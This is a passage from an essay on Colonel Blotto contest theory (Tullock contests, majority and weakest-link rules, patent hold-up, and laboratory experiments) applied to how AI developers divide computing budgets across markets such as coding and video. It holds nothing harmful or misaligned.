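That 37.5% is the same chance the weaker developer would have had on each front if both sides had spread evenly. The Tullock formula depends only on the ratio of the two amounts, and the stronger developer can always restore a ratio of 100 to 60 on the fronts that the weaker one contests. Once the stronger developer has responded, concentrating therefore can't improve the weaker developer's odds on any front and only reduces the number of fronts on which it has a chance. This is true at every exponent, so lasting specialisation needs either a feature that the plain Tullock formula lacks or a stronger developer that doesn't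 respond.

### Increasing returns

A higher exponent makes concentration worthwhile if the rival doesn't reallocate its budget. The table gives the expected number of fronts the weaker developer wins when it divides its 60 units equally among the fronts it contests. "Rival responds" means the stronger developer moves almost its whole budget to those fronts.

| Fronts contested | Lottery, rival stays even | Lottery, rival responds | Exponent 2, rival stays even | Exponent 2, rival responds |
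|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

With an exponent of 2, contesting three fronts is best if the rival keeps dividing its resources evenly. The gain over contesting all five is small compared with the risk, because the developer gets only 0.79 if the rival responds. If the rival would respond only to specialising, then specialising is worthwhile only when the chance of a response is below one in four. The exponent also has to be well above one. In this example, dropping a front starts to help at an exponent of about 1.5.

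The weaker developer can remove the risk by hiding which three fronts it has chosen. Suppose that it picks them at random and puts 20 on each. If the stronger developer puts $y$ units on a front, with $y$ above zero, it wins that front with probability

$$0.4 + 0.6\cdot\frac{y^2}{y^2+400} \;\le\; 0.4 + 0.015\,y$$

The inequality holds because it reduces to $(y-20)^2 \ge 0$. The right-hand side sums to 3.5 over five fronts and 100 units, so the stronger developer can't expect to win more than 3.5 fronts however it divides its budget. The weaker developer can therefore guarantee itself an expected 1.5 fronts. It can't expect more against a rival that puts 20 units on every front, because its chance of winning a front per unit spent is highest, at 1/40, when it puts 20 units there.

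These two plans are therefore an equilibrium, with the same payoffs as on fully decisive fronts. The guerrilla strategy can work even when luck affects who wins a front, but only if returns increase steeply enough at the start and the weaker contestant still keeps secret which fronts it leaves empty.

### Minimum scale

A minimum scale gives the weaker side a reason to specialise even when its allocation is public. Suppose that a developer needs at least 15 units to build a usable model on any front, and that a lottery decides any front where both developers reach that level. If the weaker developer puts 12 units on each front, it has no usable model and wins nothing. If it puts 15 on each of four fronts, it wins 1.71 fronts on average against a rival that spreads its units evenly.

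The rival can't undo this gain by responding. It has to spend 15 units on the fifth front to win it, because a token amount no longer builds anything. That leaves 85 units for the other four fronts, or 21.25 each, and the weaker developer still expects to win about 1.66 fronts. The earlier argument fails here because the outcome on a front no longer depends only on the ratio of the two amounts spent there.

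Even so, the developer should drop only as many fronts as the minimum forces it to drop. If it concentrated further and put 20 units on each of three fronts, a rival that responded would hold it to about 1.38. Such a minimum is probably the most realistic reason for AI developers to specialise, since a company that spreads its chips too thinly may train five models that are all too weak to attract users. The argument supports entering fewer markets only when the cost of entry is high compared with the budget, so it doesn't justify entering just one market when a company can afford to enter them all.

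### Being better at some fronts

Vu and Loiseau (2021), in *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism*, added two kinds of advantage to the game with decisive fronts. A contestant may have a head start, like the bonus that Paarporn and Marden give to established companies, or its units may be more effective than its rival's. If A is the stronger side and B the weaker, B wins front $j$ when

$$x_{B,j} > q_j\,x_{A,j} - h_j$$

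where $h_j$ is B's head start and $q_j$ is the number of B's units that one of A's units is worth there. Research and development is among their examples. Companies build on technologies they already possess, and one company's researchers and machines have different strengths from another's.

Whether a weaker developer should concentrate on the fronts where it has such an advantage is less obvious than it seems, as working the two advantages through the running example shows.

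Suppose that the fronts are lotteries and the weaker developer's units are twice as effective in coding, perhaps because it has better engineers for that work. In equilibrium, both sides divide their budgets in proportion to each front's value multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the weaker side's chance of winning there. This product is largest where the odds are even. The weaker developer's chance in coding rises from 37.5% to 55%, but its spending there rises only from 12 units to about 12.5. If its units were five times as effective, it would have a 75% chance of winning coding and should spend only 10 units on it, because another unit would do more on a closer front.

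A weaker developer has a better reason to concentrate when it is less effective on some fronts than on others. Suppose that its units count as much as its rival's in coding and mathematics, but only a tenth as much on the other three fronts. It should then put about 22 units on each of coding and mathematics and about 5 on each of the rest. The stronger developer shifts its own budget in the same proportions, so the weaker one still wins coding only 37.5% of the time.

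On decisive fronts, an advantage in effectiveness also changes which developer funds the front every time. The figures below are for the General Lotto version of the game, for which Vu and Loiseau's method gives an exact equilibrium. If the weaker developer's units count double in coding, it always funds coding, at about 15.5 units on average, and spends about 11 on each of the other fronts. The stronger developer now leaves coding empty one time in six. This equilibrium includes a lasting commitment to one front, but the weaker developer still spends nearly three quarters of its budget on the others and still chooses among them at random.

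A head start on a front can be a reason to spend less there. Suppose the weaker developer starts 10 units ahead in coding. Its rival has to spend 10 units there to catch up, and plays as if its budget were 90 instead of 100. The weaker developer's chance rises from 30% to 33% on every front, including coding, and its average spending stays at 12 units per front. With a head start of 40, the weaker developer would cut its average spending on coding to 2.4 units and raise it to 14.4 on each of the others.

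In the extreme case, the head start exceeds the rival's whole budget. Vu and Loiseau set such fronts aside because neither side has a reason to spend there. The weaker developer would win coding without spending anything and put all 60 units into the other four fronts, where it expects to win 1.2 more.

These results hold only if a lead lasts without further spending. A lead in AI may disappear within months unless the developer keeps spending to maintain it. Existing customers may also make further spending more productive, for example by showing the developer where its models fail. That would be an advantage in effectiveness, which gives more reason to spend than a head start does.

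### Valuing fronts differently

The case for lasting specialisation is clearest when the developers have different priorities, because specialising then helps the weaker one even if its rival sees everything and responds perfectly. Suppose the fronts are lotteries and the weaker developer values coding six times as much as any other front, while the stronger one values all five fronts equally. In equilibrium, the weaker developer puts about 41 of its 60 units on coding and fewer than 5 on each of the others.

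The stronger developer could exceed the weaker one's 41 units on coding, but it puts only about 27 of its 100 there, because matching 41 would take units away from fronts that are worth just as much to it. The weaker developer wins coding 61% of the time. If the stronger developer had shared the weaker one's priorities, it would have put 60 units on coding against 36, and the weaker developer would have won coding 37.5% of the time.

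The weaker contestant gains by valuing a front more than its rivals do. A small developer might value coding more than its larger rivals do because its other products depend on its coding models, or because the rivals earn their money from search or social media. The size of the coding market is a weaker reason to concentrate there, because it attracts the larger rivals too.

How much a developer values each front is hard to observe and can change. A rival that is content to lose coding this year may care much more about it after seeing how much money the winner makes. The specialist then faces a stronger competitor on the front where it has put most of its budget.

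### A rival that cannot respond

*Managing asymmetric conflict* (Dunne, Garcia-Alonso and colleagues, 2006) models a dominant incumbent that faces challengers with fewer resources, such as a government facing guerrillas or a leading company facing new entrants. The incumbent first chooses its effort, the challengers then choose how different from the incumbent to be, and finally each side decides whether to attack or defend. Challengers can win by moving second, because they attack in ways that the incumbent hasn't prepared for and its past investments prevent it from responding.

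In the running example, how much the weaker developer gains from facing a locked-in rival depends on how noisy the fronts are. Suppose that past commitments tie the stronger developer to 20 units on every front. If the fronts are decisive, the weaker one can put slightly more than 20 on each of two fronts and win both for certain, compared with an expected 1.5 from the guerrilla strategy and none from putting 12 on every front. If the fronts are lotteries, knowing that the rival can't move doesn't help, because spreading evenly is still the best reply.

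A slow rival therefore makes specialisation profitable only where returns increase, and only while the rival stays slow. We can only infer how long that is for an AI developer. A company can fairly easily move chips from one team to another when a training run ends, but it takes longer to build a sales force or a research group that knows how to train robots. Anthropic's focus on coding could rest on any of the conditions described so far, and we couldn't tell which from its spending alone.

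### Opening new fronts

Very weak contestants may gain by adding fronts rather than concentrating. Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010), in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, studied a two-stage game in which the players can first add fronts and then play Colonel Blotto on all of them. The weaker player adds fronts if the budgets are unequal enough, but the stronger player never does.

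The degree of inequality matters because, with $n$ fronts, adding more doesn't change the weaker side's expected share if its resources are more than $2/n$ of the stronger side's. A developer with 60 units against 100 expects to win 30% of the fronts whether there are five or fifty, so adding a sixth front to five wouldn't increase its share.

A developer with 30 units against a rival's 100 wins nothing on three fronts, because the rival can put more than 30 on each. With five fronts, it expects to win 0.67 of a front, or 13.3% of the total, by Roberson's formula for low ratios. With six fronts, the threshold is 0.333, so the same formula applies and gives a share of 14.8%. With seven fronts, the threshold falls to 0.286, below the developer's budget ratio of 0.3. Its share is then half that ratio, or 15%, and adding more fronts does not increase it.

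Kovenock and colleagues explain that the weaker player gains because extra fronts spread the stronger player thinly, so the weaker player more often meets a poorly defended front. With five fronts, the stronger developer puts exactly 30 units on any given front a third of the time, enough to stop its rival's whole budget. With seven fronts, it would need 210 units to put 30 on every front, and in equilibrium it never puts more than 28.6 on any of them. The weaker developer could then be sure of winning one front by sending its whole budget there, but on average it does no better than by dividing the budget among several.

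Most of the gain comes at very low ratios. At SpaceXAI's ratio of 0.35 to OpenAI, moving from five fronts to six would raise the weaker side's share only from 17.1% to 17.5%. A start-up with a tenth of its rival's budget would win nothing on ten fronts or fewer. On twenty it would expect to win one front, or 5% of the total, so it would have a chance only if the market split into many specialised ones.

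The start-up would still be using a guerrilla strategy on those twenty fronts. Its whole budget equals the most its rival would commit to any single front, so it could fight on only about two at a time. Opening fronts is compatible with concentrating, because the contestant gives its rival more places to defend but still attacks only a few of them.

All of this applies to decisive fronts. On lottery fronts, a developer with 30 units against 100 expects 23% of the total whether there are three fronts or thirty. A minimum scale can also cancel the benefit of adding decisive fronts, because a new front is useless to a contestant that lacks the resources to enter it.

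### How people play the game

The theory requires contestants to randomise over many fronts at once and make every draw fit the budget. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, tested whether people behave roughly this way, using 128 undergraduates at Purdue University. In each pair, one player had 200 tokens and the other had 120, a budget ratio of 0.6, and both divided their tokens among eight boxes of equal value. Each student kept the same role throughout and played 15 periods with decisive boxes and 15 with lottery boxes. Half the sessions began with the lottery boxes.

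| | Predicted share of boxes for the weaker player | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive boxes | 30% | 29% |
| Lottery boxes | 37.5% | 36% |

The weaker players did better on lottery boxes, as the theory predicts, and their behaviour differed between the two games in the predicted direction. When the boxes were decisive, they often left some empty, while the stronger players usually put something in every box. Only 0.5% of allocations exceeded 50 tokens, the most that either side should put in one box. On lottery boxes, allocations centred on the predicted 25 tokens for the stronger players and 15 for the weaker ones, but many students missed those amounts. In the last five periods, weaker players put exactly 15 tokens in a box only 37% of the time.

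The close match in payoffs reveals little about the weaker players' strategy, because against a stronger player who randomises correctly, a weaker one wins 30% of the boxes with any plan that spends all its tokens and puts no more than 50 in one box. On decisive boxes, however, students in the weaker role earned more when they spread their tokens less evenly, which shouldn't happen against such an opponent. The stronger players probably didn't vary their amounts enough. Their allocations to a box had a standard deviation of about 11 tokens, whereas uniform draws between 0 and 50 would have given about 14. If too many amounts were close to 25, a weaker player could gain by putting slightly more than that in a few boxes and leaving others empty. On lottery boxes, both weaker and stronger players earned less when they strayed from an even split.

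In half the sessions, Chowdhury and colleagues had the computer draw new pairs of students each period, and in the other half they kept the pairs fixed. On decisive boxes, stronger players with changing rivals left a box's allocation unchanged from one period to the next 52% of the time, compared with about 18% for those with a fixed rival. For weaker players, the figures were 36% with changing rivals and 24% with a fixed one.

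Against a fixed rival, students playing both the stronger and weaker sides earned more if they varied what they put in a given box. Against changing rivals, who couldn't connect a player with its past choices, repetition did no harm. The most successful stronger player in those sessions repeated 77 of a possible 112 allocations. AI developers resemble the fixed pairs, since they face the same few rivals for years and can study one another's products. However, a student could change every allocation within a minute, while a company that abandons robotics can't return to it so quickly.

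Avrahami and Kareev's experiment in *Do the Weak Stand a Chance?* (2009) started from the expectation that a stronger competitor always wins if a judge examines everything both have done. If the judge sees only a small sample, the weaker one sometimes wins. In their analysis, the weaker competitor gives up on enough occasions to match the stronger one on the rest, as in the guerrilla strategy. If the judge looks at one front chosen at random, the weaker side's chance of winning the comparison equals its expected share of the fronts, or 30% in the running example. Chowdhury and colleagues report that the subjects' payoffs were consistent with the theory and that the disadvantaged players gave up some fronts.

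People playing Blotto probably don't calculate equilibria. In *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) ran a large web tournament and proposed a simpler account, in which a player decides separately about each feature of a plan. For example, a player might decide how many fronts to strengthen, and separately whether to send 31 units to a front instead of 30, in case the rival likes round numbers. On each feature, the player tries to stay a step ahead of what others are likely to do. *Colonel Blotto's Top Secret Files* analyses tournaments of this kind with 6,500 subjects from two populations, and uses their decision times as evidence of how they reasoned.

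In Arad and Rubinstein's game, both players divide 120 units among six fronts, and a tie counts as a loss for both, so two players who spread their units evenly win no fronts. A player who expects an even split of 20 can abandon one front and win the other five by sending 24 to each. A player who expects this response can abandon two fronts and send 30 to each of the other four. Each step of this reasoning concentrates the units further, even though the players are equally strong.

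Concentration has a limit. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* constructs an equilibrium in which each player divides the six fronts into three pairs and splits 40 units at random within each pair, using the same split for all three. Neither player sends more than 40 units to any front, and each expects to win about 2.93 fronts. Any plan that stays within 40 units per front belongs to some equilibrium, including 40 on each of three fronts and nothing on the others, but plans that put the whole budget on too few fronts belong to none. There are so many equilibria that they hardly narrow down what a player will do, so the paper also simulates players who adapt to one another over a long period. The simulation's predictions are in line with the experimental data.

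## When victory needs a majority, every front or only one

Under total aggregation, a front is worth the same to a developer regardless of its results on the others, but this changes when success requires winning a certain number of fronts. Suppose a developer needs to win three of five fronts, one of which is coding. Winning coding matters only if the developer wins exactly two of the other four. With three or four of those it succeeds anyway, and with one or none it fails even if it wins coding. The value of a front is therefore the prize multiplied by the chance that this front decides the outcome.

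### A majority of noisy fronts

Snyder used this idea in 1989 to study how political parties divide campaign money among districts. His contestants have no fixed budgets. Each one chooses how much to spend, pays for every unit and receives a prize $w$ if it wins a majority. Kovenock and Roberson state his result for two equally placed contestants and an odd number $n$ of lottery fronts. In any pure equilibrium, each side spends this amount on every front:

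$$x = \frac{w}{4}\binom{n-1}{\frac{n-1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

The quarter is the share of the prize that each side spends in a contest over a single lottery front. The rest of the formula is the chance that the other $n-1$ fronts split evenly. With three fronts, the other two split evenly half the time, so each side spends an eighth of the prize per front. With five fronts, the other four split two and two with probability 3/8, so spending falls to 3/32 of the prize per front. The table applies the formula to a prize of 100, when each unit of spending costs 1.

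| Fronts | Chance that a given front decides | Spending per front | Total spending per side | Expected profit per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 37.5% | 9.4 | 46.9 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 31.3% | 7.8 | 54.7 | −4.7 |

The last row can't be an equilibrium. Each side wins half the time, so its average winnings are 50, and it would do better to spend nothing than to spend 54.7. Klumpp and Polborn (2005), in *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect*, prove that no pure equilibrium exists with seven or more lottery fronts. They explain that luck averages out. A contestant that spends slightly more than its rival on every front wins only slightly more than half of them on average, but when there are many fronts it almost always wins the majority. The contest then behaves like a single front where the higher spender wins, so if one side spends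 a fixed amount, its rival has reason to spend a little more.

In the equilibrium that replaces the pure one, each side chooses its total at random, still spreads it evenly over the fronts, and makes no profit on average. The pure equilibrium holds for more fronts when the outcome on each front is noisier. Klumpp and Polborn find that it holds for up to 23 fronts with a Tullock exponent of 0.5 instead of 1.

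Unequal costs can rule out a pure equilibrium at much lower exponents. On three lottery fronts, a contestant whose units cost more than about 1.55 times its rival's would, by the formula's logic, make a loss, so it would rather stay out. *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) proves that there is exactly one equilibrium with up to six fronts, and that a contestant who randomises in it uses just two levels of effort. With up to five fronts, only the contestant with the higher costs ever randomises. A pure equilibrium is guaranteed for all cost differences only if the exponent is at most 1/2 for three fronts or 1/3 for five.

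### Fixed budgets and the temptation to fight for a bare majority

All of this randomness concerns how much to spend in total. A developer whose chips would otherwise stand idle doesn't face that decision. On equal lottery fronts, its best reply to an even split is an even split, whether victory requires one front, a majority or all of them, and with seven fronts as well as with three. This is because, on any two fronts where the rival spends the same amount, the developer has the best chance of winning both, and also of winning at least one, if it divides the units it puts there equally. Whatever happens on the remaining fronts, only these two chances can matter.

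The rule still changes the odds. In the running example of 100 units against 60, the weaker developer wins each lottery front with probability 37.5%. Its chance of winning a majority is 32% with three fronts, 28% with five and 24% with seven, because luck averages out over more fronts.

A developer that needs only three fronts out of five might be tempted to fight for just three. On lottery fronts this is a mistake:

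| Fronts the weaker developer contests | Chance of a majority if the rival stays even | Chance if the rival responds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 27.5% |

A developer that contests only three of the five fronts has to win all of them, and concentrating its resources raises its chance on each by too little to make up for giving up the other two. Steeply increasing returns can make contesting fewer fronts the better choice, as they can under total aggregation. With an exponent of 2, a weaker developer that contests four fronts has a 13.6% chance of winning against a rival that spreads its resources evenly, compared with 12.0% if it contests all five. Its chance with four fronts falls to about 6% once the rival responds.

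Majority rule shifts resources more visibly when the fronts differ. In Klumpp and Polborn's model, neither candidate spends anything in districts that one of them is sure to win. If the weaker developer in the example were certain to win coding, both sides would divide all their resources among the other four fronts. The weaker one would need to win only two, and its chance of a majority would rise from 28% to 48%.

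When fronts have unequal values, a front's share of the budget can differ from its share of the value. Suppose coding and mathematics each hold 40% of the total value, video holds 20%, and victory requires more than half. Winning any two fronts is enough, so video decides the outcome as often as coding does and should get a third of the budget, compared with a fifth under total aggregation. If coding held 60%, winning it would be enough, so it should get the whole budget.

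In some versions of the game, it matters whether the fronts are fought one after another or all at once. If contestants choose their spending freely and fight three lottery fronts in sequence for a prize of 100, Klumpp and Polborn find that each spends 16.4 on the first. The winner then spends 14.1 on the second front and the loser 4.7, because winning it would only take the loser to a deciding third front that requires more spending. The winner of the first front wins overall 87.5% of the time. The two sides' expected total spending is 64, compared with 75 when they fight all three fronts at once.

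Fixed budgets remove this momentum. In *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games* (Klumpp and Konrad, 2018), each side puts the same amount on every front the contest reaches, and earlier wins and losses don't affect the odds on the next front.

### A majority of decisive fronts

A short argument settles many of the unequal cases on decisive fronts. Suppose the stronger developer puts 20 of its 100 units on each of five fronts. To win three of them, the weaker one needs more than 60 units. With 59 it can never win a majority, even if it knows the stronger developer's plan. In general, an even split guarantees the stronger side a majority whenever the budget ratio is below

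$$\frac{n+1}{2n}$$

which is 0.67 for three fronts, 0.6 for five and close to one half for many. Under total aggregation the same 59 units would win about 30% of the fronts on average. Here they are worth nothing, and the stronger side doesn't need to randomise or keep its plan secret.

Epoch AI's median estimates put Meta at 0.57 times OpenAI's computing power, just below the threshold for five fronts, and Anthropic at 0.68 times, just above the threshold for three. Both ratios are so close to their thresholds that the uncertainty in the estimates could put either company on the other side.

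Above the threshold, few exact solutions are known. Borel and Ville solved the easy case of equal budgets and three equal fronts. Neither side can outspend an equal rival on all three fronts, so each wins either one or two. Maximizing the expected number of fronts won is then the same as maximizing the chance of a majority, so any solution under total aggregation also works under majority rule. The argument fails if one side can win all three. For unequal budgets, Kovenock and Roberson could cite only Weinstein's bounds on the payoffs.

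Szentes and Rosenthal solved the three-front game without fixed budgets in 2003. In their solution for a prize of 2, each side picks a random point on the surface of a tetrahedron with corners at (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), then spends the square of each coordinate on the corresponding front. If the point is near one of the last three corners, almost all the spending goes to two fronts. On average, each side spends as much as it wins.

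Researchers use computers to solve larger games, and majority rule makes this harder. Under total aggregation, the value of putting ten chips on video doesn't depend on the rest of the plan, so a program can build the best reply front by front. Under majority rule, it has to consider which fronts the plan wins together. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński (2024), in *Efficient Method for Finding Optimal Strategies in Chopstick Auctions*, prove that no fast algorithm can find the best reply to every mixed strategy unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Whether finding an equilibrium is equally hard remained an open question.

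Another obstacle is the number of possible plans. Twenty-five whole units can be divided among twenty fronts in more than a trillion ways. If the fronts are equal, Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński can treat all reorderings of an allocation as one plan, with its amounts assigned to the fronts at random. Their program then starts with a few plans for each side, solves that small game, adds each side's best reply and repeats. This is much faster than solving the full game directly, but it gives numerical answers for particular cases rather than a general formula.

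### One side needs every front and the other needs one

When a contestant with a weakest-link objective faces one with a best-shot objective, economists usually call them the defender and the attacker. Derek Clark and Kai Konrad solved the game for lottery fronts in 2007. In the version that Kovenock and Roberson present, the defender's prize is $w_B$, the attacker's is $w_A$, and both pay for each unit they spend. If $w_B \ge (n-1)w_A$, both sides spread evenly, and their spending per front is

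$$x_A = \frac{w_A^2\,w_B^{\,n}}{(w_A+w_B)^{n+1}}, \qquad x_B = \frac{w_A\,w_B^{\,n+1}}{(w_A+w_B)^{n+1}}$$

Suppose there are four fronts, and the prize is worth 200 to the defender and 40 to the attacker. The defender spends about 16.1 on each front, five times the attacker's 3.2, so it holds any single front with probability 5/6. But it must hold all four to win, and the probability of that is $(5/6)^4$, or about 48%. The attacker therefore wins slightly more than half the time while spending a fifth as much as the defender.

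The attacker needs only one success, but it spreads its units over four fronts because each lottery front has diminishing returns. If it put its whole total of about 12.9 on one front, against the defender's 16.1 there, it would win 44% of the time. Splitting the same total into four small attacks wins 52% of the time.

Each extra front makes the defender's position worse. Its expected profit in this equilibrium is

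$$w_B\left(\frac{w_B}{w_A+w_B}\right)^{n}\cdot\frac{w_B-(n-1)w_A}{w_A+w_B}$$

With prizes of 200 for the defender and 40 for the attacker, the defender's profit is 32 with four fronts and zero with six. With seven or more, the formula gives a loss, and the defender starts to give up.

A defender that gives up abandons every front at once, because holding three out of four earns nothing. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, set out the equilibrium for such a defender. Suppose the attacker's prize is 80 instead of 40, still with four fronts. The defender spends nothing anywhere with probability 0.17, and otherwise puts 15.8 on every front. The attacker always puts 5.3 on each. When the defender fights, it holds all four fronts 32% of the time, so its expected winnings are 32% of 200. This equals its spending, which makes it indifferent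 between fighting and giving up. It can't give up every time, because the attacker would then cut its spending to almost nothing and a modest defence would be profitable.

Kovenock and Roberson prove that when fronts are decisive, the attacker instead attacks at most one, chosen at random. With prizes of 200 and 40, it stays away a fifth of the time and otherwise attacks with a random force between 0 and 40. The defender also chooses a random level between 0 and 40, and in the equilibrium they describe, it puts that same level on all four fronts. The matching levels deter a wider attack. If the levels varied independently, an attacker could hit several fronts in the hope of finding a weak one. When all the fronts are equally strong, a second, smaller attack succeeds only if the larger one does too, so the force used in it is wasted.

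The defender wins 60% of the time in this equilibrium, compared with 48% on lottery fronts. If the attacker's prize is 80, the figures are 31% and 26%. In both cases noise hurts the side that spends more, since bad luck on a single front is enough to defeat it. When the attacker's prize is 80, the defender nevertheless gives up more often on decisive fronts than on lottery fronts, with probability 0.375 instead of 0.17. It starts to give up on decisive fronts when its prize is less than $n$ times the attacker's, and on lottery fronts when it is less than $n-1$ times.

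Needing to win every front looks even worse when budgets are fixed. In the example of 100 units against 60, suppose the stronger developer has to win all five lottery fronts and the weaker one needs only one. Both spread their units evenly, and the stronger developer succeeds only 9.5% of the time. On decisive fronts, the weaker developer can put all 60 units on one front chosen at random. The stronger developer can match that on only one front, so it holds all five at most one time in five. To be sure of holding them all, it would need 300 units, 60 for each front.

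*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025) scores a plan by its expected result on its worst front, instead of by the chance of winning every front. The paper shows that an equilibrium may not exist under this rule when both sides allocate units. If only the side scored on its worst front has units to allocate, and they come in whole numbers, an equilibrium always exists and a computer can find one quickly.

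### What people do when one success is enough

Kovenock and colleagues tested the attack-and-defence game on 96 Purdue undergraduates, using four fronts and the prizes from the examples above. Half the students played with lottery fronts and half with decisive ones. Each student played 20 periods with each of the attacker's two prizes, switched roles after ten, and had a new random partner every period.

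| Fronts and attacker's prize | Theory says attack | Attacked one front or none | Attacked all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | All four | 54% | 24% |
| Lottery, 80 | All four | 51% | 32% |
| Decisive, 40 | At most one | 89% | 6% |
| Decisive, 80 | At most one | 81% | 12% |

On decisive fronts, the students playing attackers behaved much as the theory predicts. On lottery fronts, the theory predicts that attackers will spread their forces, but more than half of the students' plans concentrated on a single front or attacked nothing. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally focus on the number of fronts they need to win, which here is one. If so, the good fit on decisive fronts is little evidence that the students understood the game, because the same habit would lead them to the right answer there.

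Concentrating on one front was a mistake, but how much it reduced attackers' earnings is less clear. Kovenock and colleagues excluded attackers who spent more than twice the predicted amount, then matched each remaining plan against the defences students had used. With a prize of 40, attacks on one front earned 3.8 on average and attacks on all four earned 6.7. With a prize of 80, they earned 23.4 and 29.5. When the heavy spenders are included, the two kinds of attack earned almost the same, because many students who attacked all four fronts also spent far too much.

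Defenders came closer to the theory. On lottery fronts, they covered all four targets 92% of the time when the attacker's prize was the smaller one. When it was the larger one, they covered all four 84% of the time and none 12% of the time, close to the predicted 83% and 17%. On decisive fronts with the larger prize, they covered none 30% of the time, against a predicted 37.5%. Partial defences were rare throughout, so students seem to have understood that holding three fronts out of four was useless. They were worse at dividing units evenly, and the number they put on any one lottery front ranged from 0 to 50.

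Both sides also spent more than predicted, by 21–47% on lottery fronts and about 10–22% on decisive ones. Overspending is common in contest experiments, and here it left most players with lower profits than predicted. The defenders' success rate in the first example was still 49%, close to the predicted 48%, because both sides overspent.

### When both sides need every component

Sometimes each rival needs to control every front before any of them is worth anything. Products that depend on several patents are the standard example. *Fragmented property rights and R&D competition* (Clark and Konrad, 2006) considers two firms that compete for $n$ patents, all necessary for one product. Each patent is a lottery front. A firm that wins all of them earns the monopoly profit $F$. If each firm wins at least one, either can block the other, so they bargain and each takes half of the profit. Economists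 call this power to block *hold-up*.

A patent affects a firm's payoff only if one firm wins all the others. Winning it then raises the firm's share of the profit from half to all if the firm won the others, or from nothing to half if the rival did. Either way the patent is worth $F/2$, and each case has probability $(1/2)^{n-1}$ when the firms are evenly matched. Each side spends a quarter of what a lottery front is worth, so it spends $F/2^{n+1}$ per patent. This equilibrium holds for up to six patents.

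Adding fronts raises total spending under majority rule but lowers it when the fronts are complementary patents. With a prize of 100 and a single front, the two sides together spend 50 in both games. With three fronts, they spend 75 under majority rule and 37.5 in the patent game. With five, they spend 94 and 16. Spending falls in the patent game because, when many patents are necessary, both firms will probably win at least one, and they then share the profit equally however the patents are divided.

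A firm that already holds a patent may be sure of half the profit but get the other half only if it wins every remaining patent, whereas its rival needs just one. This is again a contest between a weakest-link defender and a best-shot attacker, with equal prizes. Clark and Konrad find that when $n > 2$ patents remain, the first firm contests them with probability $1/(n-1)$ and otherwise spends nothing. With three patents left, it competes half the time, and on average it gains nothing from competing.

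If both firms already hold a patent, neither spends anything, because the bargain will give each of them half regardless. The model assumes that every invention will be made and that spending only affects who gets there first. In a real industry, no research spending might mean no product to share, so the zero is better read as a sign of weaker incentives than as a forecast.

Clark and Konrad also compare three rules for trading patents. Under the first, firms can sell exclusive rights; under the second, they can only license them; and under the third, they can only pool all of them for joint use. Where the symmetric equilibrium exists, firms spend the same amount on research under all three rules, but profits and consumer prices differ. Their published version, *Fragmented Property Rights and Incentives for R&D*, lets firms invent around a rival's patent, which reduces the hold-up problem.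 It also finds equilibria in which a firm aims its research at holding up its rival.

Hold-up can distort the choice of front as well as the total effort. In *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects* (Choi and Gerlach, 2011), a product needs two components, one easier to develop than the other. Two firms can each work on one component in each of two periods. Suppose work on the easy component always succeeds and each attempt at the hard one succeeds half the time. Starting on different components gives the best chance, 7/8, that both exist by the end. Instead, both firms start on the easy one, which lowers the chance to 3/4.

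Firms crowd onto the easy component because a veto is easier to get there. Against a rival that has chosen the easy component, a firm that joins it expects 12/32 of the product's value, while a firm that starts on the hard one expects 11/32. When the hard component succeeds half the time, both firms choose the easy one only if it succeeds at least 79% of the time. If the two components are about equally difficult, the firms divide the work.

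Choi and Gerlach find a similar problem when one firm can develop both components and its rival, a specialist, can develop only one. The firm that can develop both may start with the specialist's component, because it has no rival on the other. If every project a firm can attempt has the same chance of success, this happens when that chance is above two thirds. The specialist then faces competition on the only component it can develop, and nobody starts on the other until the second period.

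A different patent rule removes the bias in the basic model, where the two components differ in difficulty but the firms are identical. Under *prior user rights*, firms that make the same invention independently at about the same time may all use it. A firm can then no longer take away its rival's right to use a component by duplicating the rival's work, so the two firms choose different projects.

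### Allocations under each rule

The table summarises these results for equal fronts, with fixed budgets for total aggregation and majority rule and freely chosen spending for the other rules. In the attack-and-defence rows, the stronger side is the one with the larger prize, and it needs to win every front.

| Rule | Noise | Stronger side's allocation | Weaker side's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
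| Total aggregation | Lottery | Even split | Even split |
| Total aggregation, budget ratio above $2/n$ | Decisive | Random amounts on every front | Random amounts, with some fronts empty |
| Majority | Lottery | Even split | Even split |
| Majority, budget ratio below $(n+1)/2n$ | Decisive | Even split, which always wins | No allocation wins |
| Majority, higher budget ratios | Decisive | Three fronts and equal budgets: as under total aggregation; otherwise mostly unsolved | Same as the stronger side |
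| One side needs every front, the other needs one | Lottery | Equal amounts everywhere, or sometimes nothing anywhere | Smaller equal amounts everywhere |
| One side needs every front, the other needs one | Decisive | The same random amount everywhere, or sometimes nothing anywhere | A random amount on one random front, or sometimes nothing |
| Both need every component and can bargain | Lottery | Equal amounts on up to six components; a firm that already holds one sometimes stops | Same as the stronger side, since the model's firms are equally able |

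## Which rule describes rivalry between AI developers

We can tell the four aggregation rules apart in practice by how much a developer gains from leading on one more front, and whether that gain jumps at some point. Kovenock and Roberson don't discuss AI, so matching their rules to AI developers takes inference.

### Separate markets that add up

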